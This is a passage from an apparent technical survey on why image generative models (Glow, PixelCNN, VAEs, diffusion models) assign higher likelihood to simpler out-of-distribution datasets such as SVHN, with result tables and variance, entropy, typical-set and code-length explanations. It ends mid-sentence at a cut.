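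Image processing can also introduce differences that make OOD inputs easier to detect. Before a CIFAR-10 model can accept MNIST digits, they have to be enlarged and their single channel copied into three. A detector could then recognize the digits as OOD from their lack of color alone. Resizing also usually smooths an image. For example, averaging four pixels of independent noise into one halves the standard deviation of the noise. The DataEval tutorial applies grayscale conversion and resizing only to the CIFAR-10 images. This probably made little difference there because photographs differ so much from digits, but it could determine the result for more similar datasets.

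A simple control is to convert some inlier test images to grayscale and resize them in the same way as the OOD images. If the detector flags these inliers as often as the OOD images, it is probably responding to the processing.

AUROC values have sampling error because the inlier test set is finite. Novello and colleagues replace the measured false-alarm rates with upper bounds that hold with 99% probability, then recalculate the AUROC. For maximum softmax probability on images resembling CIFAR-10, the value drops from 0.877 to 0.866, and most other methods also lose 1 to 2 points. They note that new methods often beat existing ones by less than that. However, all the methods are tested on the same inlier images and lose similar amounts, so the correction is more useful for judging how far to trust a single value than for choosing the best method.

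### The mismatch between SVHN's two splits

SVHN appears throughout this literature, and its official training and test sets do not follow the same distribution. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, showed this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of an image classifier's internal features on two sets of images:

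$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

They drew random subsets of 10,000 images and repeated the comparison five times. Two subsets of the SVHN training set had an average distance of 3.3, but a training subset and a test subset had a distance of 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

The problem shows up in generative models but hardly in classifiers, whose loss was similar on the official split and on a reshuffled one. A diffusion model and one of two VAEs gave the test images a clearly higher likelihood than their training images, although one would expect a slightly lower one. The second VAE did the same early in training, but the order reversed as it began to overfit. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler suspect that the test set contains the same kinds of image as the training set but a larger share of easy ones, which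 would explain why classifiers are hardly affected.

For OOD detection, this breaks the exchangeability that the threshold relies on. If a VAE is trained on SVHN, with validation images from the official training set and inlier test images from the official test set, the test images will tend to get more inlier-like scores than the validation images. The false-alarm rate is then likely to fall below its target and the AUROC to be too high. The experiment with 53 validation sets avoids the problem because all its images came from the extra collection.

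The remedy is to merge the official training and test sets, shuffle them and split them again. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler published such a split, SVHN-Remix, which keeps the original number of images per class in each set. Its training and test subsets are as close to each other as two training subsets are, at a distance of 3.3. The models again give training images a higher likelihood than test images.

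## Which simple datasets pass as inliers: the measurements

A VAE reconstructed images of house numbers with lower squared error than the photographs it had trained on. Squared error is only one part of a likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the full log-likelihood with models that compute it exactly, and the house numbers again scored better than the training photographs.

They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, then computed each model's likelihood for test images from its own dataset and from an unfamiliar dataset with the same image size. The models were small enough to fit on a single graphics processor but still modeled the data well. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, slightly worse than the 3.35 of the larger, original Glow.

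The same model averaged 2.39 bits per dimension on SVHN, 1.07 lower than on the CIFAR-10 test set. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model assigns an average house number roughly $2^{3300}$ times the likelihood of an average CIFAR-10 test photograph. The Fashion-MNIST model averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.83 on MNIST digits.

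The unfamiliar images were also more likely than the training images, which averaged 3.39 for CIFAR-10 and 2.90 for Fashion-MNIST, so overfitting does not explain the result. A few extreme images do not explain it either, because histograms of the log-likelihoods showed that the whole distribution for the unfamiliar dataset was shifted toward higher likelihood.

### Other models and datasets

Nalisnick and colleagues repeated both comparisons with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and in all four cases the model assigned higher likelihood to the dataset it was not trained on. RealNVP, an older flow, behaved like Glow. Choi and Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow in 2018, so it does not depend on one group's code.

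The reversal also appeared with larger and more varied training sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave the house numbers in SVHN a higher likelihood than faces. A Glow model trained on ImageNet gave a much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and a modestly higher one to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Xiao and colleagues later trained all three kinds of model. In the table, the "Glow, 2018" column shows values from Nalisnick and colleagues, and the other columns show values from Xiao and colleagues. All values are average bits per dimension, so a lower value means a higher likelihood.

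| Trained on | Tested on | Glow, 2018 | Glow, 2020 | PixelCNN, 2020 | VAE, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 4.05 | 3.57 | 4.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.39 | 3.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant images | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 15.77 | 9.38 | 10.17 | 5.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.83 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 2.18 |
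| Fashion-MNIST | Constant images | 0.34 | 1.35 | 4.01 | 4.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 8.69 | 8.96 | 7.71 | 8.89 |

The 2020 Glow fits CIFAR-10 noticeably worse than the 2018 one, yet both assign SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. The VAE has the smallest gap between the two datasets, at 0.49 bits per dimension, versus 1.40 for Glow and 1.18 for PixelCNN. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Glow and PixelCNN model every pixel, while the VAE leaves out some of the information because its code is short.

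Two of the averages for noise, 5.98 and 7.71 bits, cannot be right as described. Xiao and colleagues state that they drew every noise pixel uniformly from 256 values. Each such pixel has an entropy of 8 bits, and no model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the data. Either the images were less random than stated or the calculation contains an error. Noise is still the least likely kind of input in every column, so its rank is probably correct, but the VAE's small gap between CIFAR-10 and noise is not reliable.

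### Checks on the result

Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-likelihood of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 into its two terms, the density after the transformation and the correction for stretching. House numbers had a slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but their stretching correction was so much higher that their total log-likelihood was higher too.

To test whether the correction caused this, they trained a version of Glow that stretches space by the same amount for every image, so the correction could not affect the ranking. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, so removing the variable correction does not fix the problem. This simpler model also let them analyze mathematically how a dataset's variance affects its likelihood.

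Nalisnick and colleagues then checked whether stopping training earlier would have prevented the reversal. It would not have, because SVHN had fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 throughout training. However, *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models match fully trained ones at detection and mostly exceed them, especially when the OOD images differ greatly in content. These findings need not conflict, because Nalisnick and colleagues tracked average likelihood for one dataset pair, and detection can improve even while the OOD dataset keeps the higher average.

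An ensemble did not help either. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 from different starting parameters and averaged their likelihoods for each image. The histogram of these averages looked almost the same as the one for a single model. Averaging can remove errors that differ between models, but these five evidently shared the same error.

Swapping the datasets removed the reversal. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. SVHN test images averaged 2.06 bits per dimension under the model trained on SVHN and 2.39 under the model trained on CIFAR-10, so training on SVHN improved their score by 0.33 bits per dimension. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under the CIFAR-10 model was more than three times as large, and SVHN had the higher likelihood, which is the opposite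 of what a detector needs.

### Raw likelihood as a detector for VAEs

Xiao and colleagues measured how often a detector would rank two images wrongly, which average likelihoods do not show. They used VAEs with a 100-dimensional latent code and a categorical decoder, and compared 5,000 inliers with 5,000 images from each OOD dataset. The score was the uncorrected negative log-likelihood.

For the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.008 on MNIST, 0.074 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.193 on SVHN. The MNIST result means that a random digit scored as more anomalous than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in fewer than one in 100 comparisons. The digits had to be enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels and copied into three color channels, and the smoothing from enlargement may have contributed to the extremely low AUROC. An earlier, smaller experiment in the same paper, with 1,000 images per dataset, gave an AUROC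 of 0.161 on SVHN.

The VAE did slightly worse than guessing on photographs that resemble CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.494 on LSUN scenes and 0.465 on CelebA faces. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' similar textures. The VAE distinguished uniform noise from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.

The paper also reports a 97% false positive rate for SVHN at an 80% true positive rate. A detector with that error rate is unusable, whichever class counts as positive.

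One might suspect that this particular VAE had the wrong capacity or the wrong balance between reconstruction and the penalty on the code. Xiao and colleagues varied both:

| Change to the VAE | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.193 |
| Weight on the code penalty from 0.1 to 10 | 0.154–0.231 | 0.153–0.194 |
| Convolution channels from one quarter to four times as many | 0.110–0.237 | 0.176–0.203 |

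None of the eight variants came close to ranking either pair correctly. The largest CIFAR-10 models also overfitted their training data, so adding more capacity is unlikely to help.

With simpler training data, the same kind of VAE seemed to work well against the usual datasets. Xiao and colleagues omit the figures for training on MNIST because every method was nearly perfect. The VAE trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.982 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and noise. Its AUROC on constant images was 0.213, so the ranking was still inverted for those.

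### Dataset pairs side by side

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report raw likelihood results for ten dataset pairs. They trained two flows, Glow and ResFlow, on each inlier dataset. ResFlow is built from invertible residual networks. The next table combines their AUROC values with those for the VAEs of Xiao and colleagues. "Inversion" means an AUROC below 0.3, "overlap" means one between 0.3 and 0.8, and "correct" means one above 0.8. These limits are only a rough guide.

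| Trained on | Tested on | VAE | ResFlow | Glow | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.026 | 0.081 | Inversion |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | – | 0.028 | 0.094 | Inversion |
| CelebA | SVHN | – | 0.016 | 0.129 | Inversion |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.008 | – | – | Inversion |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.074 | – | – | Inversion |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant images | 0.258 | – | – | Inversion |
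| SVHN | Constant images | 0.213 | – | – | Inversion |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.880 | 0.736 | Differs by model |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.635 | 0.514 | Overlap |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.582 | 0.741 | Overlap |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | – | – | Overlap |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.731 | – | – | Overlap |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.943 | – | – | Correct |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant images | 0.928 | – | – | Correct |
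| Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 0.999 | – | – | Correct |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | – | – | Correct |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | – | 0.979 | 1.000 | Correct |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.992 | Correct |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | – | 0.995 | 0.991 | Correct |
| SVHN | CelebA | – | 0.999 | 0.999 | Correct |
| SVHN | MNIST | 1.000 | – | – | Correct |
| SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | – | – | Correct |
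| CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST or SVHN | Noise | 1.000 | – | – | Correct |

KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST.

House numbers pass as inliers for all three models trained on varied photographs or faces. When the training and test datasets are swapped, likelihood separates them almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that likelihood detects unfamiliar data, because the AUROC values for the two directions again add up to close to 1, as they would for a score that ignores the training data. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the sum is 1.02 with ResFlow, 1.07 with Glow and 1.18 with the VAE. For CelebA and SVHN, it is 1.02 with ResFlow and 1.13 with Glow. Likelihood separates these datasets mostly by a property of the images that hardly depends on the training data.

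Kim and Yoon also used SVHN's mismatched official split, so their values with SVHN as inliers may be slightly too high.

CIFAR-10 and CelebA behave differently because their likelihoods overlap. Their sums are 1.22 with ResFlow and 1.26 with Glow, and neither direction is close to perfect or fully reversed. Changing the sign of the score would turn 0.026 into 0.974 for house numbers, but it would not help here.

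### Simple images that do not pass

It is tempting to summarize the table as "simple images get high likelihood," but several results contradict this.

Earlier researchers had noticed that generative models often give constant images, the simplest images possible, the highest likelihood of all, and Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this for Glow. But the result depends on the model as well as the image. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST averaged 1.35 bits per dimension on constant images and 3.25 on the Fashion-MNIST test set, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. The VAE and PixelCNN trained on the same dataset gave constant images a lower likelihood than the test set, averaging 4.21 against 3.20 for the VAE and 4.01 against 2.68 for PixelCNN.

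The choice of tone probably matters too. Nalisnick and colleagues tested one flat tone on each model: black, the background of every Fashion-MNIST picture, for Fashion-MNIST, and mid-gray for CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues drew the tone at random, and for color images drew each channel separately, which produces many strong colors that rarely fill a whole photograph. This may be why the CIFAR-10 VAE ranked a constant image as more suspicious than a photograph in about a quarter of comparisons, even though constant images had far higher likelihoods on average.

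MNIST digits are another exception to the pattern that datasets simpler than the training data pass as inliers. They had the lowest AUROC of any dataset for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, at 0.008, but the VAE trained on SVHN detected them perfectly, even though they are simpler than SVHN's house numbers by one measure. When trained on each dataset, Glow needs 1.26 bits per dimension for MNIST and 2.06 for SVHN.

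Datasets that look alike to a person can also rank very differently. MNIST, KMNIST and notMNIST all contain grayscale characters, but their AUROC values for the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST were 0.201, 0.731 and 0.943.

Strong noise, the opposite extreme from constant images, is always easy to detect, but weak noise may not be. Kim and Yoon tested Glow on images of pure Gaussian noise with different standard deviations. The AUROC approached 1 for every training set as the noise grew stronger, but it rose at lower noise levels for models trained on SVHN or CelebA than for those trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The early rise for CelebA surprised them because they consider its entropy comparable to that of CIFAR-10. They conclude that entropy alone cannot explain how sensitive a model is to noise.

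### What recent papers have reproduced

The reversal for CIFAR-10 and SVHN is the best-confirmed result. Kim and Yoon reproduced it in 2026 with both flows and found the same for CIFAR-100 and CelebA against SVHN. They also confirmed that the reversal disappears when SVHN is the training set. *OOD Detection with immature Models* also found the reversal in Glow, where it was strongest when the training images were more complex than the OOD images.

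Diffusion models also show this result. They can estimate an image's log-likelihood by following it along a continuous path to pure noise and adding up the change in volume. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images, and it still gave SVHN the higher likelihood. They report a histogram but no AUROC, so one cannot compare the severity with the flow results. When they trained a diffusion model on a classifier's internal features instead of pixels, likelihood separated the two datasets better.

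The result for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST is less consistent. Nalisnick and colleagues found a clear inversion with Glow, and Xiao and colleagues found one with all three kinds of model. Kim and Yoon list the pair among the recognized failures, but their own AUROC values are 0.880 for ResFlow and 0.736 for Glow, so both flows usually ranked the digits as more suspicious. They enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the single gray channel into three, which may explain the difference. Enlargement alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Xiao and colleagues also used 32 by 32 pixels but kept one channel, and their Glow still showed the inversion. The copied channels, the training procedure or architectural details could each be responsible, and nobody has yet tested them separately on this pair.

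Some recent papers cite the reversal without testing it. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026), for example, describes it as a known limit of likelihood scores. The paper's experiments use probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that compute exact probabilities. Each circuit is trained on one class of a tabular dataset or of black-and-white MNIST, and the other classes are treated as OOD. On MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, a test based on the circuit's likelihood flagged 50% of single digits from other classes and 8% of digits from the training class. We can infer little from this about photographs and house numbers, because the training and OOD digits come from the same collection and have similar format and contrast.

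## Why lower variance and lower entropy raise the likelihood

Flows, autoregressive models, VAEs and diffusion models trained on photographs give house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. Two calculations, one comparing the datasets' variances and the other their entropies, show how this can happen even if the model has learned its training data well. An artificial example with a perfect model illustrates both.

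### An example with a perfect model

Suppose that each inlier is a list of *d* independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the model is exactly this distribution. OOD inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The model's log-likelihood for an input is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2$$

The average of $x_i^2$ is 1 for inliers and 0.25 for OOD inputs. The average log-likelihood is therefore −1.419 nats per dimension for inliers and −1.044 for OOD inputs, which is 0.375 nats higher. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a small color image, the total difference is 1,152 nats. Better training cannot remove this difference because the model already matches the inlier distribution.

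If the numbers are pixel values measured from mid-gray, the OOD inputs are simply inliers with half the contrast.

### The variance argument

Nalisnick and colleagues extend this reasoning to other models by approximating the log-likelihood with a quadratic function around a point $x_0$:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top (x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top C\,(x-x_0)$$

Here *g* is the slope of the log-likelihood at $x_0$ and *C* is its curvature, the matrix of second derivatives. Let *P* be the inlier distribution and *Q* the OOD distribution. Averaging the approximation over each and subtracting cancels the constant $\log p(x_0)$ and leaves

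$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] \approx g^\top(\mu_Q - \mu_P) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[C(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\Sigma$ measures the spread around $x_0$. If the two datasets have the same mean and $x_0$ is that mean, the slope term vanishes and the $\Sigma$ are ordinary covariance matrices. The gap then depends only on the curvature multiplied by the difference in variance. Around a peak the curvature is negative, so data with less variance get a higher likelihood.

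In the example, the curvature is −1 in every direction and the difference in variance is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Half their product is 0.375 per dimension, as before. The match is exact because the log density of a normal distribution is quadratic.

To apply the formula to images, Nalisnick and colleagues use the version of Glow that stretches space equally for every image. Its stretching correction is constant and drops out, leaving only the curvature of the Gaussian that the flow maps images to. They get

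$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p(x)] \approx -\frac{1}{2\sigma_z^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,\big(v_c^{\text{SVHN}} - v_c^{\text{CIFAR-10}}\big)$$

where $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of that Gaussian, $\alpha_c$ depends on the model's parameters, and $v_c$ is the variance of color channel *c* added up over the 1,024 pixel positions. The measured variances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, are:

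| Color channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49.6 | 61.9 | −12.3 |
| Second | 52.7 | 59.2 | −6.5 |
| Third | 53.6 | 68.1 | −14.5 |

For the first channel, this corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.22 per pixel in SVHN and 0.25 in CIFAR-10. Inserting the differences gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_z^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

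Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the parameters are. That would explain why neither an ensemble nor earlier stopping removed the inversion. In the paper's words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variance. The argument also fits the Glow trained on ImageNet, whose likelihoods rise as the variance falls from ImageNet to the two CIFAR datasets to SVHN.

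Comparing datasets cannot isolate the effect of variance, because their images also differ in content. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore grayed the images, moving every pixel value toward 128, the middle of the brightness range. This raised the model's likelihood for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, although their content hadn't changed.

### What the variance formula leaves out

The quadratic approximation is accurate only near the average image, and most real images are far from that average. The means are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some positions. The formula also does not cover ordinary Glow, in which the stretching correction varies between images and accounted for most of SVHN's advantage.

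The prediction for "whatever parameters" also depends on a simplification. The derivation accounts for how each output of the flow responds to the input value at the same position and channel. But the flow also shifts values by amounts that a neural network computes from other pixels, and the formula omits the terms this adds.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats pixels as uncorrelated. Flat images whose tone is uniformly random in each channel have a variance of 1/12 at each pixel, which adds up to 85 per channel, well above the values for CIFAR-10. The formula would therefore predict a low likelihood for these images, but Xiao and colleagues' Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, gave them a far higher likelihood than it gave photographs.

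Correlations between pixels resolve the contradiction. Suppose that two neighboring pixels each have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.9 among inliers. Let $s = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $t = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. A normal model that fits these pairs exactly has the log-likelihood

$$\log p(x_1, x_2) = \text{constant} - \frac{s^2}{2 \times 1.9} - \frac{t^2}{2 \times 0.1}$$

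The last two terms average −1 for inliers. If OOD pairs have a correlation of 0.98, the variances of *s* and *t* are 1.98 and 0.02, and the average rises to −0.62. The log-likelihood of OOD pairs is therefore 0.38 nats higher on average, even though each pixel varies just as much as it does for inliers. Smoother images gain a lot of likelihood because the model's density falls steeply as the difference between neighboring pixels grows.

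Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tested this directly on real images by fitting a multivariate normal distribution, which has only a mean and a covariance matrix and for which the quadratic formula is exact. With low likelihood as the suspicion score, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.02 with CIFAR-10 as inliers, 0.03 with CelebA and 0.00 with Tiny ImageNet. A deep autoregressive model had 0.16, 0.15 and 0.05 on the same pairs. Means and covariances are therefore enough to produce the inversion, without a neural network.

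### The entropy identity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the inversion without a local approximation. They use the entropy of a distribution of images $Q$ with density $q$, $H(Q) = -\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q(x)]$. This entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, unlike predictive entropy, which measures how spread out a single classifier prediction is over the classes.

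Let $P_\theta$ be the model and $p_\theta$ its density. For any input,

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log q(x) - \log\frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

Averaged over OOD data, the first term on the right is $-H(Q)$ and the ratio term gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the OOD distribution and the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H(Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The same steps for inliers give $-H(P) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$. Subtracting the OOD average from the inlier average yields the identity

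$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

A detector needs this difference to be positive. The KL terms usually help, because the model should fit OOD data worse than inliers. But if the inliers' entropy exceeds the OOD data's entropy by more than the difference between the two KL divergences, the model gives the OOD data a higher average likelihood despite fitting them worse.

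In the example, the model is perfect, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is 0. The other terms, per dimension, are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 - 1 - \ln 0.25) = 0.318, \qquad H(Q) - H(P) = \ln 0.5 = -0.693$$

Their sum is −0.375, so the model prefers the OOD data by the same amount as in the direct calculation.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the relative size of the terms for images, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues' results for Glow allow a rough estimate. The average number of bits per dimension that a model needs for its own dataset is at least that dataset's entropy, and one can use it as a stand-in. For SVHN, the KL term is then about 0.33 bits, the amount by which training on SVHN instead of CIFAR-10 improved the score. Both pairs look similar in this respect (values in bits per dimension):

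| Inliers, OOD data | KL terms | Entropy terms | Inlier minus OOD log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | +0.33 | −1.41 | −1.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | +0.57 | −1.70 | −1.13 |
| Normal example | +0.46 | −1.00 | −0.54 |

The image values are rough because no model fits its own dataset perfectly, which makes every entropy estimate too high. Even so, the estimated entropy terms are three to four times as large as the KL terms.

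The identity also explains why swapping the datasets removes the inversion. With a perfect model for each dataset, the entropy terms have opposite signs in the two directions, so adding the two gaps cancels them and leaves $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$. This sum cannot be negative, so the average likelihoods can be inverted in at most one direction. If the model in the example learns the data with standard deviation 0.5 instead, the other data are less likely by 1.5 nats per dimension, of which 0.69 comes from the entropy difference. The higher entropy of the OOD photographs may likewise explain part of the excellent detection by models trained on SVHN.

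### From averages to single images

A difference in averages does not by itself mean that most OOD images are more likely than most inliers. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to fill this gap. Let $\mu$ be the amount by which the average OOD log-likelihood exceeds the inlier average, and $\sigma^2$ the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods. If $\mu$ is positive, a random OOD input is more likely than a random inlier with probability at least

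$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

For the example with 3,072 dimensions, $\mu$ is 1,152 and $\sigma^2$ is 1,536 + 96 = 1,632. The probability is at least 0.9988, so the AUROC of negative log-likelihood is at most 0.0012. The bound is less useful for real images if log-likelihoods vary widely within each dataset.

### Evidence for the entropy account and its limits

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy. The AUROC of Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA rose to almost 1 when the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. This result agrees with the identity but does not isolate entropy, because noise also makes the images fit the model worse, which can raise the KL term.

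The identity is a mathematical fact, but it assumes that both datasets have densities and that the OOD data lie where the inlier density is above zero. Images may instead occupy a lower-dimensional surface in pixel space, and then the identity does not apply directly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that some models restricted to such surfaces gave MNIST a lower likelihood than Fashion-MNIST after training on Fashion-MNIST.

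They also acknowledge that entropy alone may not explain the inversion. If house numbers never occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give them zero density. The KL term would then be infinite and would outweigh any difference in entropy. Real models give house numbers nonzero density, so imperfect fit may also contribute to the inversion.

### More likely, but almost never sampled

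The OOD inputs in the example have higher likelihood than the inliers, but they are easy to detect by their squared length, $\sum_i x_i^2$. It averages 3,072 for inliers, with a standard deviation of 78, and 768 for OOD inputs, with a standard deviation of 20. The OOD average is about 29 inlier standard deviations below the inlier average, so the two groups practically never overlap. A detector that flags only low likelihood misses these inputs because their small squared lengths make their likelihood unusually high.

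Inliers rarely fall in the region of highest density because that region has so little volume. The typical inlier distance from the center is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. A thin shell at half that distance has a density $e^{1152}$ times higher than an equally thin shell at the full distance, but its volume is smaller by a factor of $2^{3071}$, or about $e^{2129}$. The inner shell therefore holds only about $e^{-977}$ times as much probability. The 977 in the exponent is the KL term again, 0.318 × 3,072.

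The region that holds nearly all the probability is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, adopt a definition from information theory. For a single input, the condition is that its negative log-likelihood lies within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the distribution's entropy:

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H(P)\big| \le \epsilon$$

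In the example, this reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\sum_i x_i^2 - d\right| \le \epsilon$, which describes a shell around the center. The paper illustrates this with a normal distribution centered on a uniformly gray image. That image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never look like it.

They suggest that image models behave similarly. For example, they never saw the Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST generate an all-black image, even though the model gives such an image very high density. Samples from the CIFAR-10 model also didn't look like house numbers.

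The analogy has limits. Wang and colleagues note that the known theorems about probability concentrating in a typical set cover only special families of distributions, which generally do not include those of natural images. The likelihoods of real datasets also overlap more than those in the example. An autoregressive model with an AUROC of 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN still gives the house number a lower likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in about one of every six pairs.

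Membership in the typical set also does not prove that an input is an inlier. Wang and colleagues describe inputs that repeat one pair of numbers throughout, scaled so that their squared length matches the inlier average of 3,072. The simplest example is a list of 3,072 ones, which independent random draws would never produce.

### Log-likelihood as a code length

Data compression also helps explain why simple images have high likelihood. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (Townsend, Bird and Barber, 2019) explains that standard coding methods can use a model's probabilities to store an image exactly in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, plus an overhead of around 2 bits. More likely images therefore get shorter codes. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets bits per dimension as the number of bits needed to compress each color value.

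Flows assign probability densities, but pixel values are whole numbers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) points out that a density model could therefore get an arbitrarily high likelihood by placing very narrow spikes on the 256 allowed values. Adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each value prevents this. The model's average negative log-likelihood on the noisy images, in bits, is then at least the average code length for the original images under a matching discrete model. *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding* (2019) treats this negative log-likelihood as the theoretical code length of a flow.

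An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, gives a theoretical code length of about 10,600 bits for an average test photograph, 7,300 for an image of a house number and 1,800 for a mid-gray image. Their random images need about 48,500 bits each, nearly twice the uncompressed size.

If an autoregressive model gives the correct next pixel value a probability of 1/2, encoding that value takes 1 bit, while a probability of 1/64 takes 6 bits. A model trained on photographs learns that neighboring pixels tend to be alike. In the smooth areas of a house number image, this prediction is nearly always right, so most values need few bits even though the training data contained no digits. Around fur or leaves, predictions are less certain and each value takes more bits.

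In the entropy identity, a dataset's entropy is the shortest average code length any method can achieve, and the KL divergence is the extra length from using a model of different data. When house numbers are coded with the CIFAR-10 model, the extra length is the part that reflects unfamiliarity, and it is small compared with the difference in how compressible the two datasets are.

Models also tend to assign higher likelihood to simpler images within a single dataset. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under autoregressive models, flows, diffusion models and networks trained to learn image features. The highest-ranked images tended to have smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas, while the lowest-ranked had intricate detail. The order remained much the same even for models trained on a single image. Because all the ranked images are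 inliers, a change of dataset cannot explain their different scores. Corrections based on input complexity, covered in a later section, are designed to remove this effect.

### What carries over to a VAE

A VAE's ELBO is lower than its log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the model's true distribution over codes for that image, $p_\theta(z \mid x)$. Averaged over OOD data, this gives

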